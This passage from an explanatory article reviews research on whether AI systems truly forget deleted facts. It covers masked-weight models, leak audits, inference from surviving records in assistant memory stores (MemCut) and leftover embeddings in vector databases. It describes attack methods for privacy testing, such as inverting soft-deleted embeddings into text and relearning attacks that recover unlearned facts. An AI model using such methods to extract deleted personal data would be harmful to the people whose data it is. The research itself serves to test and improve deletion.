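| FactScore | 10.0 | 18.7 | 34.2 | 11.9 | 16.2 | 33.3 |

These comparisons can show an effect of masking only where the ordinary model knows some of the answers. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, and the ordinary Wikipedia model got 3 of its 1,000 questions right, so masking could hardly lower the score. The clearest reductions are on T-REx and, for the model trained on web text, on TriviaQA, where its score without the store is half that of the ordinary model.

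On FactScore, however, the models without their store beat the ordinary ones. FactScore measures the share of a model's statements that are correct, so these models may have scored higher by making vaguer statements. That seems more likely than masking having put more facts into the weights.

PopQA is the closest of these tests to Karsten's case, because its questions are about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. Without the store, the Wikipedia model scores 13.5, not far below the ordinary model's 16.2. A model this small probably learns few such facts even without masking. So Karsten's birthplace is unlikely to be in the Wikipedia model's weights, but masking may be only a small part of the reason.

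That could change with larger models. In both Cornell papers, T-REx scores without the store rise with model size, and in the newer paper they also rise with more training text. Some of this increase may come from better guessing. Nobody has published such a test on a limited memory model with billions of weights, a size at which an ordinary model would memorise far more.

### How much of the 38.5% is guesswork

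In one T-REx item, the correct completion of "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" is "actor". A model whose training data never mentioned Sahni might well predict "actor", since many Indians with a Wikipedia article are actors.

The scoring also makes it easier to score well, because an answer counts if the right word is among the first five content words the model writes. "Film director, screenwriter and actor" would pass if any of those words were right. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues also report a stricter score that counts only the first word. With the store on, the largest model gets 34.6 on that measure and 58.1 on the five-word one.

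Let $g$ be the score that guessing alone would give, and suppose it is the same for both kinds of model. The share of the ordinary model's real knowledge that the limited memory model still has in its weights is then

$$\frac{38.5-g}{52.0-g}$$

The share would be 74% if nothing could be guessed, 39% if guessing gave 30, and zero if guessing gave 38.5. Nobody has measured $g$, which would require a model that had never seen the facts.

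The newer design's Wikipedia model scores 27.4 without the store. A model shouldn't do worse than guessing, so $g$ should be at most 27.4, which would mean the older model has kept at least 45% of an ordinary model's knowledge. This estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways and switching off the store may itself make a model worse at guessing.

### How facts get past the mask

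Some real knowledge may come from the 2.6% or so of facts that Feldman and colleagues' marking software misses. That seems far too few to matter, but a fact that Wikipedia repeats gets many chances to slip through. If each miss is independent, a fact with 50 mentions has a chance of

$$1-0.974^{50}\approx 73\%$$

of appearing unmasked at least once.

A single unmasked mention probably isn't enough for the model to learn the fact. Zhao and colleagues cite research suggesting that models learn a fact poorly if they see it fewer than a few hundred times. Their models went through the training text eight times, so one missed mention gives eight exposures. If masking misses 2.6% of mentions, a fact would need roughly 2,000 mentions to get 400 exposures. The training text would easily contain that many mentions of which country London is in, but not of a violin maker's birthplace.

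This fits Raeesi and Roed's observation in the audit that the few leaks seem to involve well-known subjects. Their example is Michael Jordan's sport.

The newer design has another small flaw. Its software writes a question for each marked fact to help train the search, and some of these questions give away a fact. Feldman and colleagues say that such questions put factual knowledge into the weights. They checked 790 annotations and found that this was the main fault in about 16 of them.

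T-REx also includes facts that the store may never have held. Zhao and colleagues let the model answer without a lookup when no record matches, because the fact may be common knowledge that the store doesn't cover. The audit tested only facts that had a record to delete. The 38.5% includes facts the designers never meant to keep out of the weights, so it isn't a leakage rate for deleted facts.

### What the model receives when lookup is off

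In the audit, the model can still start a lookup when lookup is off, but Raeesi and Roed describe the search as returning "unknown". Suppose the model is writing about Karsten and gets this reply to a query about her birthplace. It has learned to copy whatever a lookup returns, so it would naturally write that her birthplace is unknown. It would leak the fact only if it wrote "Aldermouth" despite that reply.

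Feldman and colleagues prevent lookups altogether. Before the model picks each token, the software subtracts 100 from the scores of the lookup tokens. This multiplies their odds by

$$e^{-100}\approx 4\times 10^{-44}$$

so the model practically never opens a lookup and has to continue in plain text. Zhao and colleagues describe their model, with its database disabled, as forced to rely on its internal parameters, which sounds closer to this than to the audit's method.

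Blocking lookups is the better test of the weights, but it can also underestimate what they hold. In training, a marked fact always came after a lookup. With lookups blocked, the model has to state the fact without one, which it has had little practice doing, so it may fail even if the weights hold the fact.

Which method matters more depends on who is querying the model. An ordinary user of a system that returns "unknown" after a failed search will see something like the audit's result. But the Cornell model is public, and anyone who downloads it can block the lookup tokens with a few lines of code. An operator worried about a determined attacker should therefore focus more on the results with blocking.

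### An exact match of zero and a recall of 0.18

The audit's scoring is also strict, counting an answer as leaked only if, after some tidying, it is the same as the right answer or an accepted alias. This can matter a lot. In the countries Base store, with prompts that start a short profile for the model to continue, none of the 100 deleted facts leaked with lookup off, but token recall was 0.18.

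Token recall is the share of the right answer's words that appear in the model's answer, and token precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the right answer. If $a$ is the model's answer and $o$ the right one, then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|a\cap o|}{|o|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|a\cap o|}{|a|}$$

where the bars count words. Precision here was only 0.042, so the answers were much longer than they needed to be.

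At least two quite different explanations fit these averages:

- Every right answer is a single word, and 18 of the model's 100 answers contain it, along with about three other words. The model has then given 18 right answers, all of which the exact match rejected.
- Every right answer has two words, and 36 of the model's answers contain one of them, in a text of about nine words. The shared word could be "of" or "Republic", and the model may not have given a single right answer.

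The published F1 score, which combines precision and recall, doesn't help to choose between them. It is 0.067, and both explanations predict about 0.068.

Even if the first explanation is right, the model may have guessed the answer rather than remembered it. Someone who answers "English" whenever asked for a country's official language will sometimes be right. Distinguishing memory from lucky guessing would require a control model that was never exposed to the fact.

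Average recall counts partial overlap, but it still sets an upper limit on how often the model gave the whole right answer, because each such answer has a recall of 1. In this set, that limit is 18%. Across all 12,228 tests, average recall is 3.8% based on the published figures and 2.3% for the released store alone. Not counting answers that use a different name for the same thing, the model therefore stated the deleted fact in between 0.11% and 3.8% of all tests. Even the upper figure is low, but it is more than thirty times the lower one.

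Exact-match scoring also penalizes answers from the weights more than answers from the store. With the records in place, precision and recall in the same set are both 0.840. This suggests the answers were nearly always completely right or completely wrong, probably because they were copied from the store. With lookup off, the model writes freely for up to 12 tokens, and one extra word can cause a right answer to be scored as wrong.

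The 0.11% rate comes from just 14 leaks, eight of them in the sports stores. It doesn't change noticeably without the three stores where the system hardly worked even before deletion. The released store had no leaks, but the test covered only 100 facts. The true leak rate there could be as high as 3%, since at that rate a test that small would still produce no leaks about one time in twenty.

Raeesi and Roed write that the weights behave much like those of a model that had never seen the facts. They didn't test such a model or ask an ordinary one the same questions. If an ordinary model of the same size also scored close to zero after being told "unknown", we could learn little about masking from the low leakage rate. Zhao and colleagues trained an ordinary model that would suit this comparison.

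So the two figures are compatible. The 38.5% comes from lenient scoring on sentences that are often guessable, many of them about common knowledge. The 0.11% comes from strict scoring on facts that had a record in the store, after the search had returned the answer as unknown. It seems that this model rarely states a deleted fact after a failed lookup. Its weights probably hold a good deal of common knowledge, but how many specific facts they hold is still unclear.

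### Tests that don't rely on the model's answer

A model can hold a fact and still not state it. Researchers have developed three kinds of test to deal with this.

The simplest compares likelihoods. Instead of asking where Karsten was born, the tester checks whether the model gives "Aldermouth" a higher probability than other towns. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a question $q$ in this way, as the share of pairs in which a right answer beats a wrong one:

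$$K(q)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbb{1}\left[S(a)>S(w)\right]$$

Here $A$ is a set of right answers, $W$ is a set of wrong ones, and $S$ is the score each answer gets. A model that scores answers at random averages 0.5.

The score can be the probability that the model gives to an answer, or it can come from a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Gekhman and colleagues tried both on three ordinary models and found more knowledge in the models with the probe than with the probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An exact match on one short answer, as in the audit, would miss such a fact.

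A probe can learn things from its own training data that the model's weights don't hold. If most of the violin makers in that data come from Aldermouth, the probe may learn to predict Aldermouth more often. The tester should therefore train the probe on facts that nobody deleted, then compare its results on the deleted facts with those from a never-exposed control.

Relearning tests go further by changing the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) gave an attacker some of the facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten. The attacker fine-tuned the model on those facts, then asked it about other supposedly forgotten facts that couldn't be worked out from the first set. If the model answers correctly, it must still have held those other facts. On facts learned in pre-training, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy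 that the models had before unlearning with the methods of the time.

They also found that tests using facts learned in fine-tuning can make unlearning look more robust than it is. This is another concern about the Cornell results on TOFU, which involve only facts learned in fine-tuning.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models passed a relearning test, resisting fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models given other safety training could withstand. They could still use the information when it was supplied in the prompt. A limited memory model is meant to have the same two properties, but these models had them because the text was left out of pre-training altogether, which is isolation rather than masking.

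Neither the Cornell papers nor the audit reports a probe or a relearning test on a limited memory model. They do compare likelihoods, using the loss on returned values and TOFU's truth ratio, but only for facts about invented authors, not facts from pre-training.

Relearning would suit these models particularly well. A tester could take 1,000 deleted birthplaces from Wikipedia, fine-tune the model on 800 of them as plain sentences without lookups, and then ask about the other 200. The fine-tuning would teach the model to answer directly, so an unfamiliar format could no longer explain a failure. The tester could also mix made-up birthplaces for other people into the training data and check whether the model learns the true ones in fewer steps.

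The comparison needs a control in either case, because a true birthplace may be easier to guess from a person's name than a made-up one. The ideal control is a second limited memory model whose training text never mentioned the 1,000 birthplaces. Training this control would be expensive for a large commercial model but is affordable for the Cornell model, since Zhao and colleagues say a complete training run takes less than nine days on a single H100, a high-end AI chip.

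### Weights that hold the fact anyway, and weights that can be removed

An ordinary model with document retrieval has a more basic problem, because nobody tried to keep the facts out of its weights. In Feldman and colleagues' results, an ordinary model scores 42.5 on TriviaQA with retrieval and 18.6 without it. Their limited memory model, trained on the same web text, scores 36.9 with its store and 9.2 without it. If an operator emptied both external stores, the ordinary model would still get about twice as many questions right as the limited memory model.

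The gap would probably be much wider with a large model. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, scores 67.3 on T-REx without any store, which is higher than Zhao and colleagues' largest limited memory model scores with one. Deleting a famous person's Wikipedia article from a large model's document collection would do very little to make the model forget that person.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) instead let the model memorise text, but try to control where it is stored. All documents share some of the model's neurons, and the rest form a pool of "sinks". Each training document has an identifier that switches on the same small set of sinks every time the document appears. Training on other documents tends to overwrite what the shared neurons have memorised about a given document. That document's sinks are mostly off during that training, so they keep what they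 have learned, and the memorised text gradually collects there. After training, the operator can switch the sinks off.

They report that this isolated memorised text in models of up to about a billion weights, and that the models still generalised well. Feldman and colleagues point out that the knowledge nevertheless stays inside the model. An operator can read a record in a store before deleting it, but has to test a group of neurons to find out what it holds.

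Another difference is that sinks belong to documents rather than facts, so they suit a publisher who wants a text removed better than they suit Karsten. If her birthplace appears in five articles, it may be spread over five sets of sinks. If a fact appears in thousands of documents, training will probably store it in the shared neurons as general knowledge, and switching off the sinks wouldn't remove it. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), by the same three researchers, continues this work. Feldman and colleagues count it among the efforts to separate knowledge from a model's other abilities during pre-training.

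## Whether the remaining records give the fact back

After the operator deletes records 1 and 2, records 3 and 4 together still reveal Karsten's birthplace. Raeesi and Roed didn't test combinations like this, but Zhang and colleagues did in MemCut, where no single surviving record reveals the secret.

### Sufficient sets and cuts

A sufficient set is a group of records that together imply the fact but would not if any one were missing. A cut is a set of records that includes at least one member of every sufficient set, so deleting a cut leaves no way to work out the fact from the remaining records.

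Suppose the small store also has three records about Karsten's twin brother, and assume that the twins were born in the same town.

| Record | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Maud Karsten | Birth Hospital | Fenwick Infirmary |
| 4 | Fenwick Infirmary | Location | Aldermouth |
| 7 | Piet Karsten | Twin Of | Maud Karsten |
| 8 | Piet Karsten | Birthplace | Aldermouth |
| 9 | Piet Karsten | Birth Hospital | Fenwick Infirmary |

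There are now three sufficient sets:

- records 3 and 4 (her hospital and its location)
- records 7 and 8 (her twin and his birthplace)
- records 4, 7 and 9 (her twin, his hospital and its location)

Deleting records 3 and 8 removes her hospital and her brother's birthplace, but records 4, 7 and 9 still give the answer. Deleting records 3 and 7, 4 and 7, or 4 and 8 breaks all three sets of records that give the answer. No single deletion does, so these three pairs are the smallest deletions that work.

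The choice of which records to delete affects what other information is lost. Records 3 and 7 both mention Maud Karsten. Deleting records 4 and 8 instead would remove a hospital's location and her brother Piet's birthplace, although neither the hospital nor Piet asked for a deletion.

Write $D$ for the records that state the fact, $\mathcal{S}$ for the collection of sufficient sets, and $X$ for everything the operator deletes. Zhang and colleagues count the fact as forgotten if

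$$D\subseteq X\quad\text{and}\quad X\cap S\neq\varnothing\ \text{ for every } S\in\mathcal{S}$$

Here $D$ is records 1 and 2, so deleting records 1, 2, 3 and 7 is enough. But the definition covers only the sufficient sets that someone has listed.

### Deleting the message that states the secret

MemCut contains 456 secrets in 15 invented conversations between a user and an assistant. Each conversation has about 2,900 messages and covers one to three months. Zhang and colleagues designed the secrets and clues by hand and had GPT-6, a commercial model, write the dialogue.

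In one conversation, the user mentions that Arden Advisory, a firm their company has hired, belongs to Nina Shah, the wife of the company's chief financial officer, Ravi Shah. The user later asks the assistant to forget this. Seven other messages imply the fact without stating it. Together they establish four links: the company hired Arden, Nina owns it, she is married to Ravi, and Ravi is the chief financial officer. Two messages support each link, and one message supports two links.

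Someone needs one message for each link to work out the secret, so there are eight sufficient sets of messages. But deleting both messages for any one link hides it. The average secret in MemCut has about eight clues and 16 sufficient sets, and hiding it requires deleting at least three messages.

Zhang and colleagues checked that the questions test memory. Each question has four answer options, and the model may decline to answer. To get a question right, it has to choose correctly with the options in two different orders. A test model got no questions right without the conversation or with only the most helpful single clue, but 96–99% right with all the clues together.

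The researchers then measured two kinds of recovery after a deletion. Native recovery is the share of secrets that the system still produces through its own search. Residual recovery is the share that the same model produces when the researchers skip the search and give it every relevant surviving record. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms for human memory, native recovery roughly measures what is accessible and residual recovery what is available.

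The tests covered five stores with four models. Turn RAG stores every message word for word and retrieves single messages. Session RAG stores the same text but retrieves whole sessions. MemoryBank adds daily summaries, Nemori rewrites stretches of conversation as short narratives, and LightMem keeps merged summaries without the original text. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages among the four models. The deletions also removed everything the system had derived from the deleted messages.

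| Store | Native, before deletion | Native, disclosure deleted | Residual, disclosure deleted | Native, ten more deleted | Residual, ten more deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn RAG | 91–95 | 57–60 | 96–99 | 8–11 | 41–46 |
| Session RAG | 48–70 | 17–29 | 97–99 | 4–11 | 54–64 |
| MemoryBank | 89–91 | 40–44 | 93–99 | 13–17 | 72–76 |
| Nemori | 89–96 | 53–65 | 85–94 | 25–33 | 52–57 |
| LightMem | 83–89 | 63–77 | 89–94 | 20–23 | 39–43 |

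Deleting the disclosure (the messages that state the secret) made the assistants much less likely to reveal it, but hardly changed what someone could work out from the store. With Turn RAG, the assistant still answered more than half of the questions from ordinary messages that its search returned.

In the last two columns, a model chose ten more messages to delete. Native recovery with Turn RAG then fell to about 10%, so an operator who tested the system only by asking it questions might think the problem was nearly solved. Residual recovery was still above 40%. Zhang and colleagues call the proportion that the ordinary test misses the hidden-risk share:

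$$\frac{\text{residual}-\text{native}}{\text{residual}}$$

For Turn RAG, it rose from 5–9% before any deletion to 39–42% after the disclosure was deleted, and to 76–82% after the ten extra deletions. This makes sense because the cleanup and the questions use the same search software. The cleanup removes the clues that the search finds easily, and later questions are likely to miss the rest.

Residual recovery is a demanding test of deletion, since a real user would have to find the right messages among thousands. It most closely matches the situation of someone who has stolen the store or can keep asking follow-up questions. Zhang and colleagues also wrote every secret to leave clues in other records, so the benchmark can't measure how often real secrets do.

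### Why ten more deletions weren't enough

Ten deletions should have been more than enough, since no secret in MemCut needs a cut of more than five messages, but the right messages were hard to find. The software searched the store with the user's deletion request, took the 20 closest messages as candidates, and had the model choose ten to delete.

The seven Arden clues ranked 3rd, 14th, 22nd, 36th, 45th, 53rd and 141st in similarity to the request. Some ranked below messages that weren't clues, such as a booking at the Arden Hotel and a note about a different Nina, who worked in HR. The 20 candidates included only two clues. The model deleted both, but they supported different links, and each link still had another message supporting it. The list of 30 candidates included a note whose deletion would have left one link with no support, but the model kept it, perhaps because it looked like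 a routine hiring record. The model hid the secret only when it had 50 candidates, by deleting both messages about the Shahs' marriage.

The same thing happened across a larger group of secrets. These are averages for 144 of them, using Turn RAG and one of the models:

| Candidates | Messages deleted | Deleted messages that weren't clues | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 52.1% |
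| 20 | 20 | 15.5 | 50.7% |
| 60 | 10 | 4.5 | 39.6% |

Deleting all 20 candidates barely helped and removed ten more irrelevant messages. Choosing from 60 candidates helped much more and removed one fewer irrelevant message. Across three stores and two models, widening the search this way lowered residual recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 points.

With 60 candidates, the deletions broke 92–93% of an average secret's sufficient sets in Turn RAG and LightMem, but 31–40% of the secrets were still recoverable. If a secret has 16 sufficient sets and the operator breaks 15 of them, the secret can still be recovered from the last one.

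The count of irrelevant messages also understates the waste, because a deleted clue counts as relevant even if the model never completes a cut. The system has then lost a true record without gaining any secrecy. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much worse the assistants became at other tasks.

Secrets that connect several people or organisations, like the one about Arden, were the hardest to remove, even though deleting the right records would have taken the fewest deletions. Excluding Session RAG, an average of 72% of them survived the ten extra deletions, compared with 24% of secrets that depend on adding up values. Their clues share names with the request but little of its wording, so a similarity search ranks those clues low.

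Following names from record to record might therefore work better, since every Arden clue involves Ravi, Nina or the firm. Zhang and colleagues suggest this approach but didn't test it. It would suit a store of triplets particularly well, because an operator could start from Karsten's records, find Fenwick Infirmary in record 3, and go straight to record 4.

### Leftovers that came from the deleted record

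The clues in MemCut were in the conversation independently of the disclosure. Two other experiments tested material that the system had generated from a record and that remained after the record was deleted.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in users' conversations with an assistant. The assistant's software summarised the key facts of each session, and the researchers then tried five ways of deleting a code. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B, an open model:

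| What the operator does | Codes still recoverable |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| Removes the code from the original messages | 21% |
| Also rewrites the summaries from the cleaned messages | 0% |
| Removes the code from the messages and the summaries | 0% |
| Replaces the code with "[REDACTED]" everywhere | 0% |

Removing the codes from only the original messages made no difference, because the summaries still held them. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same result, with 22% recoverable after the messages-only deletion and none after the three deletions that changed the summaries. The deletion test covered only 50 conversations, so a true rate of a few per cent could also have produced these zeros.

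The 21% is probably too low for ordinary facts. Without summaries, 79% of the codes were recoverable before any deletion, so summarising had already discarded most of them. Chen and colleagues found that their summaries tended to lose exact strings but kept facts that can be reworded about as well as the original messages did. A summary is more likely to keep "born in Aldermouth" than a random code, and if it does, the birthplace will still be in the summary after the original message is deleted.

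Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, add a control that was never given the fact. They gave one copy of an assistant a code and a matched copy a neutral message. The software summarized each conversation, deleted the original message, and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases and in 64% of another 200 that used less familiar material, while the control never recovered it.

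This is less surprising than it sounds, because the "summary" was the messages joined together word for word. In a more informative later experiment, each code had three parts: a region, a word and a number. The store held these only as separate labelled records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three small models rebuilt the exact code in 62–99% of cases, depending on the model and the material, and the controls again never did. When the number was missing, no model produced the whole code, but they still gave the region in at least two thirds of cases, a leak that a test counting only complete answers would miss.

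Scoring can also miss complete answers. Saleh and colleagues found that two of the models scored zero under one answer format, although about three quarters of their replies contained the code. The scoring software checked the wrong part of the reply.

Recovery fell to zero when the operator removed every summary that depended on the deleted message and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. This supports the critics' rule that deletion should extend to derived copies. But the software had a perfect record of where each summary came from, which a real assistant may not have.

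An assistant can also save a recovered code as a new record. When Qwen had already recovered the code, saving it raised the number of later sessions in which Qwen gave it again from 64 to 76 out of 76, and from 58 to 69 out of 75 with the less familiar material. The other two models showed little or no benefit. A filter that blocked saving the exact code prevented the new record, but the models could still read the code from the old summary.

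Something similar happens in real products. In an example by Ohrimenko, a user removed a sensitive fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked the assistant to forget it. Copilot later repeated the fact because it was still in the chat history.

### Has a system forgotten what it can still work out?

A model can use either Saleh and colleagues' code fragments or MemCut's clues to rebuild something the operator deleted. The fragments exist only because the user disclosed the code, so a control that was never given the code doesn't have them, whereas the clues would be there even if the user had never stated the secret.

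Turn RAG derives nothing from the messages, so once the disclosure is deleted, the store is the same as if the user had never mentioned the secret, assuming the rest of the conversation would have been unchanged. A never-exposed control would therefore also answer 57–60% of the questions. Deleting the disclosure made the system forget all 456 secrets by the never-held criterion, but at most 4% of them by a secrecy criterion, under which nobody should be able to get the fact out of the system.

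The best argument for the never-held criterion is that deletion should only undo a disclosure. Under this criterion, users who take something back end up where they would have been if they had never said it. The location given for Fenwick Infirmary is correct and useful to its patients, and Karsten has no obvious right to have it removed. Under a secrecy criterion, a system could also, oddly, fail to forget something nobody ever told it.

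The best reply is that MemCut's clues differ considerably from the hospital's location because they come from the user's own conversations with the assistant, which gives the user a much stronger claim to have them deleted too. An operator who has read the deletion request also knows exactly which fact the user wants hidden, and so has a reason to protect it that an operator whose system never received the secret does not have. The clues are also typically spread over eight sessions and about a month. A colleague with access to all those messages might never connect them, but an assistant with Turn RAG did so more than half the time.

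A defender of the never-held criterion could answer that this is a reason to restrict who can question the assistant rather than to delete true records. Such a restriction would help against a curious colleague, but not against someone who steals the store.

People who accept the never-held criterion can still disagree about what it requires. *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) compares the system after a deletion with its state just before it stored the value. In one example, a database records that Alice's area code is 949, and later that she lives in Irvine, where the only area codes are 714 and 949. If she deletes the area code, her city still narrows the code down to two. Nobody could have inferred that just before she entered the code, so the city must be deleted too. If she had entered the city first, the city could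 stay, even though the database would look the same at the time of the deletion.

Replaying the history without the area code gives a different result. Alice entered her city separately, so it would stay in either case. The two versions of the criterion differ only when the supporting record was added after the record to be deleted. In MemCut, most of the clues come before the record to be deleted, so most of the recoveries would not count as failures under either version.

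MemCut is therefore strong evidence against telling a user that the fact is gone, but not against the narrower claim that deletion undoes the disclosure. A company that chooses the never-held criterion should at least warn users when the remaining records still reveal the fact, and let them decide what else to delete. The person who asked about Arden might be willing to delete a dinner invitation and a restaurant booking that reveal the Shahs' marriage, but not the contract with the firm.

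### The cost of keeping one secret

The most detailed measurements of this loss come from research on editing weights. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, taught models about the families of 100 invented people. They counted a fact as forgotten only if nobody could deduce it from the facts that remained. If Camila's husband is Xavier, and Xavier is Wyatt's father, their rules imply that Wyatt is Camila's child. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would prevent the deduction. When used to remove a single fact, the four unlearning methods they tested either left too many of the supporting facts in place or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

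In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing only a cut does less damage. Using facts about Harry Potter characters in two newer models, they removed the target facts alone, the targets with all the supporting facts they had found, or the targets with a cut. The table gives their results for gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the chosen facts. The middle column shows how much the chains of supporting facts weakened, on a scale from 0 to 1.

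| Model and facts removed | Supporting chains weakened | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, targets only | 0.55 | 89% |
| Gemma, all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% |
| Gemma, a cut | 0.69 | 91% |
| Qwen, targets only | 0.80 | 89% |
| Qwen, all supporting facts | 0.96 | 71% |
| Qwen, a cut | 0.93 | 75% |

Removing everything changed Gemma's answer to every nearby question. The cut avoided this but left many of the chains usable. With Qwen, the cut worked nearly as well as removing everything and did only slightly less damage.

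Deleting records from a store avoids this kind of damage. On five databases, Chakraborty and colleagues found that meeting their standard took few extra deletions on average. But their software used a supplied list of rules connecting the data, and nobody has such a list for everything a language model can infer.

Derived records make deletion more expensive, because a system like the one in *Forget the Lineage* loses each of them along with any of its sources. If a summary depends on $f$ messages and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, the probability that it survives is about

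$$(1-p)^f$$

which falls quickly as $f$ grows. The system can write the lost summaries again from the surviving messages, at the cost of one model call per affected session, and this restored the quality of its answers.

But rewriting can restore a deleted fact when the surviving messages imply it. A model that summarises records 3 and 4 might well write that Karsten was born in Aldermouth, and the store would then state her birthplace again. Chen and colleagues' test couldn't reveal this problem because it used random codes, which the rest of a conversation doesn't imply.

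New records can also reveal a deleted fact. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, point out that a guarantee that holds at the time of deletion may fail as more data arrives. Suppose the operator deletes records 1, 2, 3 and 7, and a user later adds that Maud and Piet Karsten are twins. Together with record 8, which is still in the store, the new record reveals the birthplace again. To prevent this, the operator would have to check every new record against the deleted fact, which would require keeping some form of it.

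## Copies that deletion does not reach: index files, backups and outside tools

In many databases that hold embeddings, a deleted record's embedding is still on the disk, although we have so far treated deleted records as gone from the store.

### How a vector database deletes

A vector database stores embeddings and finds the ones closest to a query. To avoid comparing the query with every entry, many of these databases use a graph that links each entry to some of its nearest neighbours. The usual kind is a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph. A search starts at one entry, moves to the linked entry closest to the query, and repeats this until no linked entry is closer than the current one.

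Removing an entry can break these paths. Suppose the only links to record 3 in the violin maker's store run through record 1. If the software removes record 1 from the graph, no search will find record 3 either. Repairing the links takes time, so the software usually marks record 1 as deleted instead, which is called soft deletion. Searches still pass through record 1 but leave it out of the results. Its embedding stays in the index file until someone rebuilds the index, which may never happen.

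Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, checked three such systems by loading each with 5,000 Wikipedia passages and deleting 500. In ChromaDB, ordinary queries no longer returned the 500, but the index file still held all their embeddings. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function, so an application can only hide entries. The researchers couldn't read Weaviate's index directly, but its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests but doesn't prove that the entries were still there.

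### What a leftover embedding gives away

Software can turn an embedding, which is a list of numbers, back into approximate text. Chakraborttii and colleagues used a public model of this kind on the deleted entries. They assumed an attacker, such as a dishonest employee, who can read the disk or a backup, because ordinary queries don't reach these entries.

| Deleted data | Entries | What they recovered |
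|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text about living people | 98 | 46.4% of places, 25.5% of people's names |
| Invented patient records | 1,000 | 73.4% of genders, 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth |
| Real intensive-care notes | 100 | Almost nothing |
| Photographs of faces | 158 | The right person in 99% of cases |

Some of this could be guesswork, since a guess at a patient's gender is right about half the time. The surnames are better evidence, because when the researchers gave the software 200 lists of random numbers, 42% of the outputs contained a person's name, but none contained the surname of anyone in the data. The researchers also picked 50 deleted Wikipedia records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining records, and recovered something correct from nine of them.

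The researchers identified the face in each deleted photograph by comparing it with photographs still in the store, so the method wouldn't name someone whose pictures had all been deleted.

The real clinical notes were hard to recover because the model had learned from ordinary text. After further training on medical text, the overlap between its output and the original notes rose from about 0.01 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, similar to the 0.21 for Wikipedia passages. Text that is almost impossible to recover from an index file today may therefore become much easier to recover once someone trains a better model.

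The Cornell store would leak less through its embeddings than a store of whole passages, because its keys represent only the subject and relation of each triplet. A leftover key might reveal that the store once held Maud Karsten's birthplace, but not that the town was Aldermouth. The town is stored in the value as ordinary text, which a soft deletion could also leave on the disk.

Even if nobody reads the disk, a soft-deleted entry can affect what other people find, because searches still pass through it. In a test with 1,000 passages, removing 50 entries instead of only marking them as deleted changed 95% of the neighbours that searches returned. All the queries were close to the deleted entries, so ordinary searches would probably change much less. But if a system's results still depend on a deleted record, the system is not in the state it would be in if it had never held that record.

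### Rebuilding the index or destroying a key

The obvious solution is to rebuild the index from the remaining records, which took 2.25 seconds in a test with 500 deleted entries. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the deleted entries and destroying the key, which leaves numbers that look random. This was about 900 times faster, at 2.5 milliseconds. However, the scrambled entries stay in the graph and interfere with searches, which then found only about 90% of the results they should have. The researchers recommend repairing the links as well.

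The paper reports that the deleted text was still recoverable after the index was rebuilt but not after the key was destroyed. This comparison is unfair because it counts a copy of the index that the attacker made before the rebuild, but not one made before the key was destroyed. That copy would be just as readable, which the paper lists among the limitations of its method. Neither approach affects backups made earlier.

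A store could keep its embeddings encrypted on disk from the start and decrypt them only in working memory. Every backup would then hold only encrypted embeddings, and destroying the key would make them all unreadable, as long as no backup included the key.

The operator also has to erase the key properly. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that SQLite, a common database program, doesn't wipe a deleted row from the disk, so someone could recover a key stored there much as they could recover a soft-deleted record. They suggest keeping keys in separate hardware.

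Their software also issues a signed certificate for each deletion. The certificate proves that the operator signed a statement about changing the key at a certain time, which may be useful to an auditor, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. Garg and colleagues point out that no company can prove this in general, since a dishonest one could have made a secret copy.

### A store that reveals nothing about its past

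Naor and Teague, in *Anti-persistence* (2001), set a formal ideal for the store itself, called history independence. The physical state of a history-independent store reveals what the store contains now and nothing about how it came to contain it. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be two sequences of additions and deletions that end with the same contents, and let $\mathrm{mem}(\sigma)$ be the physical state after the sequence $\sigma$. The store is history independent if

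$$\mathrm{mem}(\sigma_1)\overset{d}{=}\mathrm{mem}(\sigma_2)$$

for every such pair. The condition compares distributions because some stores use random numbers.

Suppose the software keeps a list of violin makers. One version adds each new name at the end and leaves a gap when it deletes a name. Another keeps the names in alphabetical order and closes the gap after a deletion.

| What happened | List with gaps | Alphabetical list |
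|---|---|---|
| Add Brandt, Karsten and Abel, then delete Karsten | Brandt, (gap), Abel | Abel, Brandt |
| Add Brandt, then Abel | Brandt, Abel | Abel, Brandt |
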